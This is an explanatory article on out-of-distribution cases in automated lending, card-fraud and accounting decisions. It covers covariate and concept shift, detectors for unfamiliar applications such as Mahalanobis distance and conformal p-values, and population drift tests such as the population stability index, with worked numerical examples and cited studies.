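# Handling out-of-distribution cases in automated financial decisions

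## What an out-of-distribution case is in finance

An out-of-distribution (OOD) case is one unlike the cases a model was trained on. The term comes from machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past examples and applies them to new ones. Lenders, card issuers and accounting departments use such models to approve loans, stop suspicious payments and post entries to a company's books, often without a person checking each one. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones. Three invented cases show different ways in which they may not.

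A woman applies for a personal loan. She lives on advertising income from a video channel, and nobody in the lender's files has had that kind of income.

At another lender, the March applications look much like the February ones. But a government relief programme ended on the last day of February, so every applicant now has a new bill to pay.

A manufacturer lets a neighbour put solar panels on its roof and takes part of the rent in electricity. The monthly amount is ordinary and the neighbour is a long-standing supplier, but the company has no accounting policy for such a contract.

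The video maker is an unfamiliar input in a business that is otherwise unchanged. More information about her would help, and so would a loan officer who knows her trade. In March the population of applicants has changed, and sending any one of them to a loan officer achieves little because no single applicant looks unusual. The roof contract is different because there is no rule for how the company should record it. More past invoices would not supply that rule, so somebody with the authority to decide has to set it.

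### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let X stand for what the system knows about a case (income, debts, credit score) and Y for the outcome (the borrower repays or defaults). P(X) describes how often each kind of case occurs. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", describes how often each outcome follows for a given kind of case. Their product, P(X, Y), describes how often each combination of case and outcome occurs. The training distribution is P(X, Y) for the population that supplied the model's records. A credit model estimates P(Y|X) but not P(X).

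Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a lender that always worked through branches launches a phone app, and the share of applicants under 25 rises from 5% to 30%. If 23-year-olds with a given income and debts default as often as before, only the mix of applicants has changed. The model may still get worse because the population has moved to a region where the training data are thin (Wang, 2026, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*).

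Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same inputs imply a different risk. This happened with American credit scores during the pandemic, when the same score came to imply a higher risk of missed payments. A Wall Street Journal analysis of loans opened in mid-2021, reported in Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, found that credit cards and personal loans went unpaid at rates more typical of borrowers scoring 25 points lower. For car loans, the gap was 10 points. According to *The Role of Credit Scores*, which calls its evidence suggestive, a likely cause is that people whose scores rose during the pandemic differed financially from people whose scores had risen earlier.

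The score left out that difference, and tables of data often have such omissions. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts tables with images, where human labels stay consistent from one picture to the next. A row in a loan file omits savings, family help and job security. When these change across the population, the relation between the recorded fields and default changes too.

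Real episodes usually mix the two shifts. Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, followed American borrowers through the pandemic. The share with subprime scores (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18%, a change in P(X). The overdue share of subprime car debt rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15.2% in the third quarter of 2023, a change in P(Y|X) if X is the score band. When the economists recalculated the 2023 figure using each borrower's late-2019 score, they got 10.4%. The overdue share of all car debt was 3.5% in both calculations. Much of the apparent deterioration in subprime debt came from better payers moving out of the subprime band. The 10.4% is an imperfect comparison, because a four-year-old score sorts borrowers less sharply than a fresh one and would narrow the gap in overdue rates between bands even in quiet years. Driscoll and colleagues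 do not offer it as the "true" rate. Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, report that the upward migration later began to reverse, so a model refitted at its height would have faced another shift.

A shift can also happen within one quarter. Early in 2025, missed payments on American federal student loans began to appear on credit reports again after a long pause. According to the New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), the delinquency rate on student loans rose from below 1% to nearly 8%, and more than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost over 100 points on their credit scores. Some of them had presumably been behind for a while, since credit bureaus received no reports of missed payments for a year after payments resumed. Someone with a credit score of 700 could therefore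 be months behind on a student loan in 2024, but this was much less likely by the middle of 2025.

A change in how common the outcome is alters both P(X) and P(Y|X). If card fraud doubles from 2% to 4% of disputed payments while fraudulent and honest payments each look as they did before, the odds of fraud roughly double for every disputed payment, including those that look harmless. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, lists this separately as "label shift", but for a model that estimates P(Y|X), it is a concept shift.

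The video maker fits neither definition well, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) explains. The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Outside that support, any value of P(Y|X) is consistent with the training distribution. Two models can therefore agree on every past borrower and still give this applicant a 2% and a 60% chance of default, and the lender has no evidence in its files to favour either. The question of whether the relation between X and Y has changed for her also has no answer. Chen and Xia address this by comparing new cases mainly with nearby old ones. That is sensible if applicants with similar recorded fields carry similar risk, but the lender does not know whether this holds for a new kind of income.

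The practical harm from any of this is harder to measure. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, surveyed banks in the United Kingdom in August 2020, and about 35% of the banks reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The survey did not measure how far performance fell or what the decline cost.

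### Rare cases, outliers, frauds and errors

An applicant's rarity is a poor guide to how unfamiliar she is to a lender. A surgeon who earns 900,000 a year may be one applicant in 5,000, but a lender with two million files has 400 like her and a fair idea of how they repay. The video maker ticks "self-employed" and enters 3,100 a month. Every field on her form is near the middle of its range, but she is unfamiliar because of something the form doesn't record.

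An applicant can also be out of distribution because of an unusual combination of values, even if each value is common. Many applicants are 67 and many started their first job last year, but perhaps nobody in the files did both. *Two-stage Modeling for Prediction with Confidence* (Chen, 2022) describes a 34-year-old in a public credit dataset who had been 90 days or more late 15 times, against an average of 0.21, but only once between 30 and 59 days late. The count of 15 is extreme, and its combination with only one shorter delay is even more unusual.

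An outlier is a point far from the rest of a dataset that the analyst already holds. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish outliers from out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, which appear only once the model is in use. An outlier in the training records is therefore part of what the model learned from, even if the model learned it poorly. Lu and colleagues define OOD mainly by categories absent from training, which suits tasks such as classifying photographs of animals. A loan has two possible outcomes and the lender has seen both many times, so in credit the novelty lies in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome.

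Fraud depends on intent, so it can follow a familiar pattern, as when someone tests a stolen card number with a string of small purchases. An honest customer's first payment from a new country, meanwhile, may resemble nothing in her history. Fraud and unfamiliarity do get confused, though. In *DNN-GDITD*, a paper from Mastercard, Chudasama, Surisetty and colleagues (2024) use synthetic card-dispute data with three labels: legitimate dispute, fraud by a third party, and fraud by the customer, which makes up only 8% of the data. A neural network tends to assign a case of some fourth type to one of these three labels. The researchers argue that existing detectors have difficulty telling such a case from a member of the rare class, because both are scarce.

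A model can make prediction errors on familiar cases. If it gives each of 100 familiar borrowers a 4% chance of default, about four should default, and none of those four defaults is evidence of a fault. A model can also be right by luck about a case it has no basis for judging.

### Why models give no warning of their own

Most models compute their output the same way whether a case is close to thousands of training records or far from all of them. For example, logistic regression, the standard method in credit scoring, adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the fitted sum is −3 + 0.5n, where n is the number of late payments, and the probability of default is 1/(1 + e^−sum). The model returns 4.7% for a borrower with no late payments, 12% for one with two, and 98.9% for one with fifteen. If no borrower in the records had more than four, the 98.9% comes from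 extending a straight line well past the data.

For late payments, the direction is at least plausible. But if a clerk enters a monthly income of 300,000 when the applicant wrote 3,000, a model in which higher income lowers risk will return a default probability close to zero, and the result will look just as precise.

Failures are harder to notice in tree ensembles because the predictions always look reasonable. A decision tree sorts borrowers into groups using tests such as "more than three late payments?" and returns the average outcome in the group where the case lands. An ensemble combines many trees. If a tree's last split on late payments is at three and 31% of the borrowers above it defaulted, the tree returns 31% for a borrower with four late payments, for one with fifteen, and for one with 98 because somebody used 98 as a code for "unknown". *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*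 (2019) explains that each prediction from a random forest, a common type of tree ensemble, is a weighted average of training outcomes and so cannot fall outside their range.

Neural networks can be very confident about inputs far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows this for the most common design, which behaves like a collection of straight-line pieces. A check that uses only the network's output cannot catch these inputs. The same paper shows that networks whose response depends on distance to stored reference points instead give nearly even odds far from the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) builds trees whose stated uncertainty similarly grows as a case moves away from the training records. A firm that keeps its ordinary model has to add a separate detector score.

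### The path of an automated decision

The model is one step among several, and most of the places for a safeguard lie outside it.

| Stage | What happens to a loan application | Where a safeguard can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Software confirms that the fields are complete and within permitted ranges | Stop impossible values; catch a type of income with no matching category |
| Model | The fields become a probability of default | Compute a separate score for how unfamiliar the inputs are |
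| Threshold | The system compares the probability with a cut-off, say 10% | Add a third result, "refer to a person", beside approve and decline |
| Action | The lender pays out or declines | Offer a smaller first loan, or require a signature |
| Later outcome | The borrower repays or defaults | Compare predicted with actual default rates |

Chen's design puts its check between the model and the threshold. Cases that fail the check go through a further calculation, and a person handles any that remain undecided.

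A card payment goes through the same stages within moments, and the mildest safeguard is a temporary hold. For an invoice, the model proposes an account, the action is the posting, and the only later stage is a review by an accountant or auditor. As the roof contract shows, the input stage matters so much for invoices because software has to check whether a policy exists for that type of contract before any model chooses an account. The March applicants would pass every check made on a single application, so their problem can be found only by pooling many applications or waiting for the outcomes.

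### Label delay

Label delay, the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether it was right, is long in lending. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts it at 12 to 36 months in credit scoring and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives only several days for card fraud. The difference probably depends on whether the customer's silence or the end of a dispute counts as the outcome. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and waits 18 months for outcomes will have made 18,000 loans before it learns how the first month's loans turned out. Early missed payments give a hint sooner, but a concept shift that leaves the applications looking the same can't be detected until some outcomes arrive.

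*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) attributes bias in performance estimates to cases where the decision or the outcome affects which labels arrive. Delay alone only makes an estimate out of date. Both sources of bias occur in lending. A default can show up in month five, while full repayment is certain only at the end of the loan, so the early labels are disproportionately defaults. Rejected applicants never produce a label at all, which is known as the problem of selective labels.

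*Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (New York Fed, 2026) describes another real case involving student loans. Most borrowers owed their first payment in October 2023. Because missed payments stayed off credit reports for a year and default takes 270 days of missed payments, new defaults first appeared in the last quarter of 2025. There were about 1 million that quarter and 2.6 million more in the next. Anyone who had built a default model on older records would have waited two years to test it. Those records would also have been of limited help, because only about one in four of the new defaulters had been behind on student loans in 2019.

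### Debits, credits and the ledger

At the action stage in accounting, a company records each transaction as a journal entry, a dated record of equal debits and credits, and posts it to the general ledger, the full set of the company's accounts. A debit increases an asset or an expense and reduces a liability, the owners' equity or income; a credit does the opposite. If the company pays 1,200 in cash for a laptop, it debits Equipment 1,200 and credits Cash 1,200. If the software debited Office supplies instead, the entry would still balance, and no default or customer complaint would expose the mistake.

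## Detecting a single unfamiliar application or transaction

A case-level detector compares the fields of one application or payment with those of past ones. It doesn't need outcomes, so it can run just before the decision without waiting for labels. But it uses only the recorded fields, so detecting a change like the one in March requires a test on the whole batch.

### Fixed checks

The simplest detector is a list of rules. For example, a range check stops an age of 212 or a negative income. It helps to set two limits for each field. The first marks impossible values, which the software sends back for correction. The second marks the edge of the range in the training records. The borrower with fifteen late payments is within the first limit but outside the second.

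A category check compares each coded field with the codes in the training records. It has to run before the software turns text into numbers, because that conversion can hide an unfamiliar code. A common method gives each known type of income its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies. A new type gets a 0 in every column, but in some set-ups a row of zeros already stands for "salaried", so the model scores somebody paid in cryptocurrency as an employee.

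Missing fields cause a similar problem. Many systems replace a blank income with the average income, which makes that applicant look more typical than almost anyone else. The check for unfamiliar applications therefore has to use the original form, before any blanks are filled.

Rules can also flag implausible pairs of values, such as an age of 22 and fifteen years in the same job. But a form with 50 fields has 1,225 pairs of fields, which is too many to write a rule for each, so a system needs a score to detect unusual combinations.

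### Scores for unfamiliarity

The model's confidence is the larger of its two probabilities, for default and for repayment. Using it to detect unfamiliar cases requires no extra computation, but in practice it is low for borderline cases instead. An applicant with a 45% chance of default gets a confidence of 55% even if the lender has ten thousand borrowers like him. The logistic regression described earlier gave 98.9% confidence for the borrower with fifteen late payments, a case the records did not cover. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, explain why neural networks behave the same way. A network divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each outcome, and these regions can extend without limit. Confidence drops near the border between regions and stays high in large areas where there were no training data.

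Ensemble disagreement is measured by training the same kind of model several times with different random starting values and comparing the outputs. Where records are plentiful, the models have to fit the same facts, and their estimates for a borrower might fall between 11% and 13%. Where there are no records, nothing constrains the estimates, so one model may give 4% and another 45%, but the models may also agree. Ulmer and colleagues argue that combining several networks widens the uncertain strip along the border between classes but is unlikely to remove the confident areas far from the data. In a random forest, the spread among the trees is the same for 15 late payments as for 98, because each tree gives the same answer for both.

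Mahalanobis distance can work on the input fields alone, without the prediction model. It measures how far a case lies from the average case, allowing for the way the fields vary together. Take two fields, log income and log existing credit limit (the total that other lenders already let the applicant borrow). Standardise both, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation, and suppose that their correlation is 0.8. For an applicant at (a, b), the squared distance is

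d² = (a² − 2 × 0.8 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.8²)

An applicant at (2, 2) has a high income and a high limit, and her squared distance is (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4. An applicant at (2, −2) has the same income but a low limit, and her squared distance is (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40. If the two fields follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 99% of applicants have a squared distance below 9.2, so a cutoff there flags only the second applicant. Each of her values is ordinary by itself, since about one applicant in 22 is at least two standard deviations from the average on any given field.

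The correlation explains the difference. Applicants with an income of 2 have limits that average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The first applicant's limit is 0.4 above that average, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. The second applicant's is 3.6 below it, or six standard deviations.

The second applicant may be an excellent borrower, such as a doctor who moved to the country last year and has a good salary but hardly any local credit history. Her distance shows only that the lender has few borrowers like her, not whether she would repay. A flag is therefore a poor reason to decline her, and the lender has to decide separately what to do instead.

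The formula also treats the records as one oval cloud. Suppose a lender's customers are all students or pensioners, with an average age of about 45. A 45-year-old applicant can then get a distance close to zero, even though the lender has no customers that age.

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this by measuring the distance to the closest training cases, for example the tenth closest. The 45-year-old has no neighbours nearby and so gets a high score. However, every field counts in the distance, including fields with no bearing on risk, and recording income in thousands changes the score unless income is standardised. Neighbour distances are also large wherever cases are thinly spread. The surgeon with 400 similar borrowers in the files may look unfamiliar because those 400 have widely different incomes. A variant called the local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of cases around her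 with the density around her neighbours, who are just as spread out, and so gives her a more ordinary score.

Density models estimate P(X) itself and flag cases where the estimate is low. They can represent several clusters and curved relations between fields, but they have many more quantities to estimate. With dozens of fields, even two million records leave most combinations of values empty, so the estimates for those combinations depend heavily on the form of model the analyst chose.

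Another way to detect an unusual row is to measure its reconstruction error, the difference between the row and an autoencoder's copy of it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then rebuilds the row from them. Trained on ordinary rows, it should rebuild unusual ones badly. In the credit example, the simplest linear version would compress income and limit into one number, their common level, and rebuild both fields from it. It rebuilds (2, 2) perfectly but turns (2, −2) into (0, 0), a large error. However, it also rebuilds (20, 20) perfectly, although that point has a Mahalanobis score of 444 and no applicant is anywhere near twenty standard deviations above the average. A system that uses reconstruction error therefore still needs a range check to catch such extreme values.

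None of these scores would reliably flag the applicant who lives on advertising income from videos, because they all use the same recorded fields. Adding a question to the form about the source of self-employed income would help more in her case than a better detector.

### From a score to a p-value

A squared distance of 40 means little until somebody decides how high is too high. The cutoff of 9.2 assumed a normal distribution, and financial fields rarely follow one closely even after taking logs. A calibration set removes the need for this assumption. The lender sets aside n familiar cases that played no part in fitting the score, computes the score for each, and compares a new case with them:

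p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new applicant, the applicant's conformal p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the standard formula with the inequality reversed, for scores where lower values are more unusual.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 999 others, she is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places when everyone is sorted by score, so her chance of being in the top five is 5 in 1,000. This holds for every score in this section. Even a useless score gives the promised false-alarm rate, but it catches few unfamiliar applicants.

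The method assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this assumption. If wages rise by 10% between 2024 and 2026, a calibration set from 2024 will not match applications from 2026, and the false-alarm rate will drift away from the one the lender chose. Payments raise a further problem because one merchant may account for thousands of rows, which may not be independent. The choice of calibration cases also determines what a flag means. A lender that calibrates a default model's detector on funded loans will flag applicants of the kind it used to reject, which is useful because it has no repayment outcomes for them. If it calibrates on all applications, many of these applicants will pass as familiar.

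The promised false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe standard conformal p-values as valid only "marginally". With 999 calibration cases and a flag at p ≤ 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values whose guarantee holds for the particular calibration set in hand. That guarantee is more relevant to a lender that calibrates once and then runs the detector for a year, because an unrepresentative calibration set would affect the false-alarm rate all year.

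### Why most flags are false alarms

The chance that an applicant with a p-value of 0.005 is familiar depends on how many applicants are unfamiliar, so the p-value does not mean that this chance is 0.5%.

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, of which 200 are unfamiliar. Its detector correctly flags 80% of the unfamiliar applications (160) and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,800 (998). Only about 14% of the 1,158 flags are correct, and the detector misses 40 unfamiliar applications.

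A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct but misses more unfamiliar applications. If lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% also lowers the detection rate to 50%, the lender gets 100 true flags and about 100 false ones. Whether that is better depends on what a missed case costs and how many files the staff can read. In real use, the lender would not know that there were 200 unfamiliar applications, because its data doesn't record which applicants are unfamiliar. It can estimate the share of correct flags by having someone read a random sample of flagged files, but estimating the misses requires reading unflagged files too.

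A lender can try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, instead of fixing the false-alarm rate. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × α/m, where m is the number of cases and α the target rate, and flags the first k cases. Conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set depend on one another, but Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive and that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, again on average over calibration sets.

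This needs a much larger calibration set than a single test does. With 100,000 applications, a target of 10% and 999 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 applications have that p-value. Even if all 200 unfamiliar applicants had it, along with the 100 or so familiar ones that would by chance, the total would be only about 300. With 9,999 calibration cases, the smallest p-value is 0.0001, and 100 applications are enough.

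### Experiments on tables of data

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure below 50% means the detector tends to score familiar cases higher. AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar cases are, so a detector with an AUROC of 90% can still be wrong about the vast majority of the cases it flags.

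Much of the careful early work used hospital records. Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a stay, using 21,139 stays from a Boston hospital and 38,072 from hospitals across the United States. They then tested whether confidence, ensemble disagreement and similar measures could detect unfamiliar patients. In the first test, they multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 to imitate a device fault or clerical error. For most models, the AUROC for detecting the altered records fell as the error grew, to well below 50%, which is worse than chance. An autoencoder, a simple density model and two of the methods that combine varied networks did not have this problem.

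The second test held out whole groups of patients, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted as emergencies. No method, including the autoencoder and the density model, could reliably tell these groups from the patients in the training data, except for newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's. The models predicted death less well in the emergency group in Boston, with an AUROC of 71% to 74%, against about 85% for most of the models on patients overall. Yet their uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing at identifying that group.

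Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, repeated the exercise with 24 detectors on newer hospital data. An autoencoder detected cases from an entirely different data source almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 96.5% when trained on one source and 99.8% when trained on the other. When the detectors were trained on patients over 70 and younger patients were treated as unfamiliar, every detector was close to guessing. Some of this failure may be unavoidable, because if younger and older patients have mostly the same recorded values, no function of those values can separate them well. But the detectors also had difficulty when one value was ten times too large, which is an obvious difference. The best AUROC on that test was 84%.

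A flag is most useful if it marks cases the model gets wrong, but the evidence that flags do this is weaker. In *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*, Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025) separated flagged rows from the rest in ten public tables. In a table for predicting income, accuracy was 80% on the unflagged training rows and 27% on the flagged ones. But they set the thresholds by eye from graphs and then used the drop in accuracy to confirm the split, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how well a preset threshold would work.

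Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MacrOData*, ran 14 detectors on 2,446 tables, 790 of which contain real anomalies such as frauds and equipment failures. They argue that the earlier standard collection of 57 tables made nearest neighbours look better than it is, because most of its outliers stood out across many fields at once. Some of their own artificial outliers have ordinary values that break the usual relation between fields, like the applicant at (2, −2). Over all tables, nearest neighbours had an average rank of 6.7 and LOF 6.2. OutFormer, a tabular foundation model (a model pretrained on many tables that predicts on a new one from examples supplied with the query), had the best average rank, but that rank was 4.8, so other detectors often beat it on individual tables.

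OutFormer did worse in a test by another group. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied rows from people or firms absent from the examples. In their illustration, a marketplace sorts listings by product type. It should pass a new seller's listing if the product type is known and flag it if the type is new. On 14 tables with this structure, OutFormer reached a mean AUROC of 68%, below the 74% of plain nearest neighbours.

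Almost every detector confused a new source with a new category. In a table of hand gestures, the foundation model's median confidence was 0.98 for known categories from familiar people and 0.76 for an unknown category. It was lowest, at 0.51, for known categories from new people, which the model should have accepted. The usual random split hides this problem because it puts rows from the same people into both the examples and the test. When Wu and colleagues replaced familiar sources with new ones among the rows to be accepted in six of the tables, the AUROC of all eight detectors tested fell by 5 to 16 points.

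The exchangeability problem arises again when a card network calibrates on a random sample of payments. The network will mostly compare new merchants with existing ones, and will flag too many of the new ones. To address this, Wu and colleagues remove a group of sources from the examples, score the removed rows with the remaining examples, and use those scores as the reference. Their detector combines three distances and the model's confidence, each measured against that reference. Its mean AUROC was 82%, the highest of the 17 detectors they compared. It beat the best detector from other researchers by 7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and on its worst table it was no better than guessing. When they treated a different category as the unknown one, its mean AUROC fell to 69%. New merchants and fraud are part of the paper's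 motivation, but the tables it discusses concern subjects such as hand gestures, dementia and forest cover.

| Test | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital measurement multiplied by 1,000 (Azizmalayeri and colleagues) | 14 | 89 | 71 | 92 |
| Patients outside the trained age group (Azizmalayeri and colleagues) | 46 | 52 | 49 | 52 |
| Unknown category, all rows from new sources (Wu and colleagues) | 57 | 71 | 74 | 82 |
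| Held-out type of card dispute (Chudasama and colleagues) | 48 | 78 | not tested | 91 |

The figures are AUROC in per cent. In the hospital rows, the first three columns are for a standard neural network, and the last column gives the best result with any network. The hospital and card-dispute studies computed Mahalanobis distance on a network's internal representation of each record, while the figure for new sources uses the input fields.

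Two studies tested detectors on financial data. Chen imitated a lender that rejects risky applicants by training a network on a public credit dataset and removing from the training records every borrower whose predicted default risk exceeded 50%. He then trained ten networks on the remaining borrowers and flagged any test case for which the variance of the ten predicted probabilities exceeded 0.001, a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The simulated rejects made up 2% of the test cases. This method flagged 5.4% of all test cases, including 96.2% of the simulated rejects. Halving the variance threshold caught all the rejects.

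By these figures, about 36% of the flags were simulated rejects, much better than the 14% in the earlier example, mainly because the target group is ten times as common. With 200 unfamiliar applicants in 100,000, about 5% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The task was also fairly easy. The networks' predictions depended mostly on three counts of late payments, so the simulated rejects were probably people with many late payments, and a range check might have found a good part of the group. A fixed limit on variance has another drawback in lending. If ten networks estimate an applicant's risk at anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, the applicant still passes as familiar, even though the estimates differ by up to a factor of eight and the risk determines the price of the loan.

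The card-dispute figures in the table come from Chudasama and colleagues at Mastercard, who used 143,670 rows of synthetic data. They trained on the two kinds of fraud and treated legitimate disputes as the unfamiliar type. No card issuer would be in that position, since legitimate disputes are among its most common records (46% of this dataset). A new kind of fraud might also resemble the old kinds more closely than legitimate disputes do. Using the model's confidence to detect the unfamiliar type worked no better than guessing. The researchers' method reached 91%, and at the reported threshold it correctly classified about 85% each of the familiar and unfamiliar disputes. At those rates, 100,000 cases with 200 unfamiliar ones would produce roughly 15,000 flags, of which 170, or about 1%, would be correct.

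## Detecting a change across all incoming cases

If 20% of a lender's applicants have always fallen in its riskiest band, but 300 of this month's 1,000 do, something has changed. If the true share were still 20%, the monthly share would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so 30% is nearly eight standard deviations too high. A detector that examines one application at a time would flag none of the 300, because the lender has thousands of past borrowers like each of them.

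To find such a change, the lender has to compare a recent sample of cases with a reference sample. The reference sample comes from the training records or from a past period when the model worked well. The recent sample might be this month's applications.

### The population stability index

Credit departments usually make this comparison with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the cases into bands, by credit score or by any other field. If e is a band's share of the reference sample (the "expected" share) and a is its share of the recent sample (the "actual" share), then

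PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where the sum runs over the bands. Bands that grow and bands that shrink both add a positive amount.

| Risk band | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The total is 0.063. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the usual rule, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. This population therefore counts as stable, although its riskiest band has grown by half. If the three bands default at 2%, 5% and 15%, the expected default rate across all applicants has risen by nearly a quarter, from 5.5% to 6.8%.

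The PSI depends only on the sizes of the bands. If the band that grew from 20% to 30% were the safest and the band that shrank were the riskiest, the PSI would still be 0.063, but defaults would fall.

The cut-offs are conventions, and they vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2. They also ignore sample size, although two small samples from the same population can differ a good deal by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, build on a 2020 result by Yurdakul and Naranjo that gives the size of these chance differences. With B bands, n cases in the reference sample and m in the recent one, the PSI of an unchanged population approximately follows

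(1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

where χ²(B − 1) is the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. From this formula one can work out the value that the PSI exceeds by chance 5% of the time:

| Cases in each sample | 3 bands | 10 bands | 20 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.060 | 0.169 | 0.301 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |

With 200 cases in each sample and 20 bands, the PSI exceeds 0.1 in about 95% of months when nothing has changed. The PSI of 0.063, which is classed as "stable", is five times what chance would explain if each sample has 1,000 cases and there are three bands.

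A critical value from the formula is better than the fixed rule, but the lender can use it only to tell whether the population has changed at all. With 100,000 cases in each sample, a move from 50/30/20% to 49/30/21% gives a PSI of 0.0007, almost six times the critical value. The change is real, but it may not matter to the lender. To judge whether it does, the lender has to multiply the new shares by the bands' default rates, as above.

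The approximation also needs enough data. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected cases in every band. In their simulations with 200 cases in each sample, the PSI's false alarm rate reached 6.1% instead of the intended 5%. The PSI cannot be calculated if either sample has no cases in a band. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that compares each sample with the average of the two, still works if only one sample has cases in the band. With 200 cases in each sample, its false alarm rate was lower (about 4.3%), but it detected a real change in 27% of simulations, compared with 32% for the PSI.

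The choice of bands can also change the conclusion. Suppose the analyst splits the high-risk band in two, each half with 10% of the reference sample, and finds that their shares are now 8% and 22%. The same applicants then give a PSI of 0.121, which is above the 0.1 cut-off, because the split captures a shift towards the riskiest end that the single wide band hid. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend reporting the result for several different numbers of bands, which at least shows whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

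### Two-sample tests

Other tests don't use bands. For a single numeric field, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative shares. If 60% of last year's applicants earned less than 3,000 a month and 52% of this month's do, the gap at that income is 8 percentage points. An analyst can estimate how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the largest one by pooling the two samples, randomly splitting them into two groups of the original sizes, measuring the largest gap again, and repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with at least as large a gap.

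Testing each field separately can miss a change in how fields are related. In the earlier example, income and existing credit limit had a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation fell to zero while each field kept the same distribution, single-field tests would have no change to detect. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this change because it compares whole cases. It measures whether pairs of cases from the same sample are more alike, on average, than pairs with one case from each sample.

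Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and test it on cases held out of training. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier is right only half the time, it has found no difference. A logistic regression on income and limit would miss the lost correlation because it only adds up the two fields, but a tree ensemble could learn that a high income with a low limit usually means a new case.

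Monitoring repeats these tests, so false alarms add up. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the results are independent. They usually aren't, because every test uses the same reference sample, and an odd sample can cause repeated alarms. At the same 5% rate, a lender that tests 50 fields separately would average 2.5 false alarms a month.

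The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable risk of a false alarm equally among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of monthly tests at or below 5%, set each test's false-alarm probability to 5%/12, or about 0.4%. The 5% limit holds even if the tests depend on one another, but the stricter threshold makes a real change harder to detect.

### Undetectable harm and harmless alarms

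All these tests use only the inputs, so they can't detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. Suppose default rates double in all three bands while the mix of applicants stays at 50/30/20%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm in 5% of months, and a larger sample won't help. The tests also can't detect the effect of the March applicants' new bill if the form doesn't ask about it.

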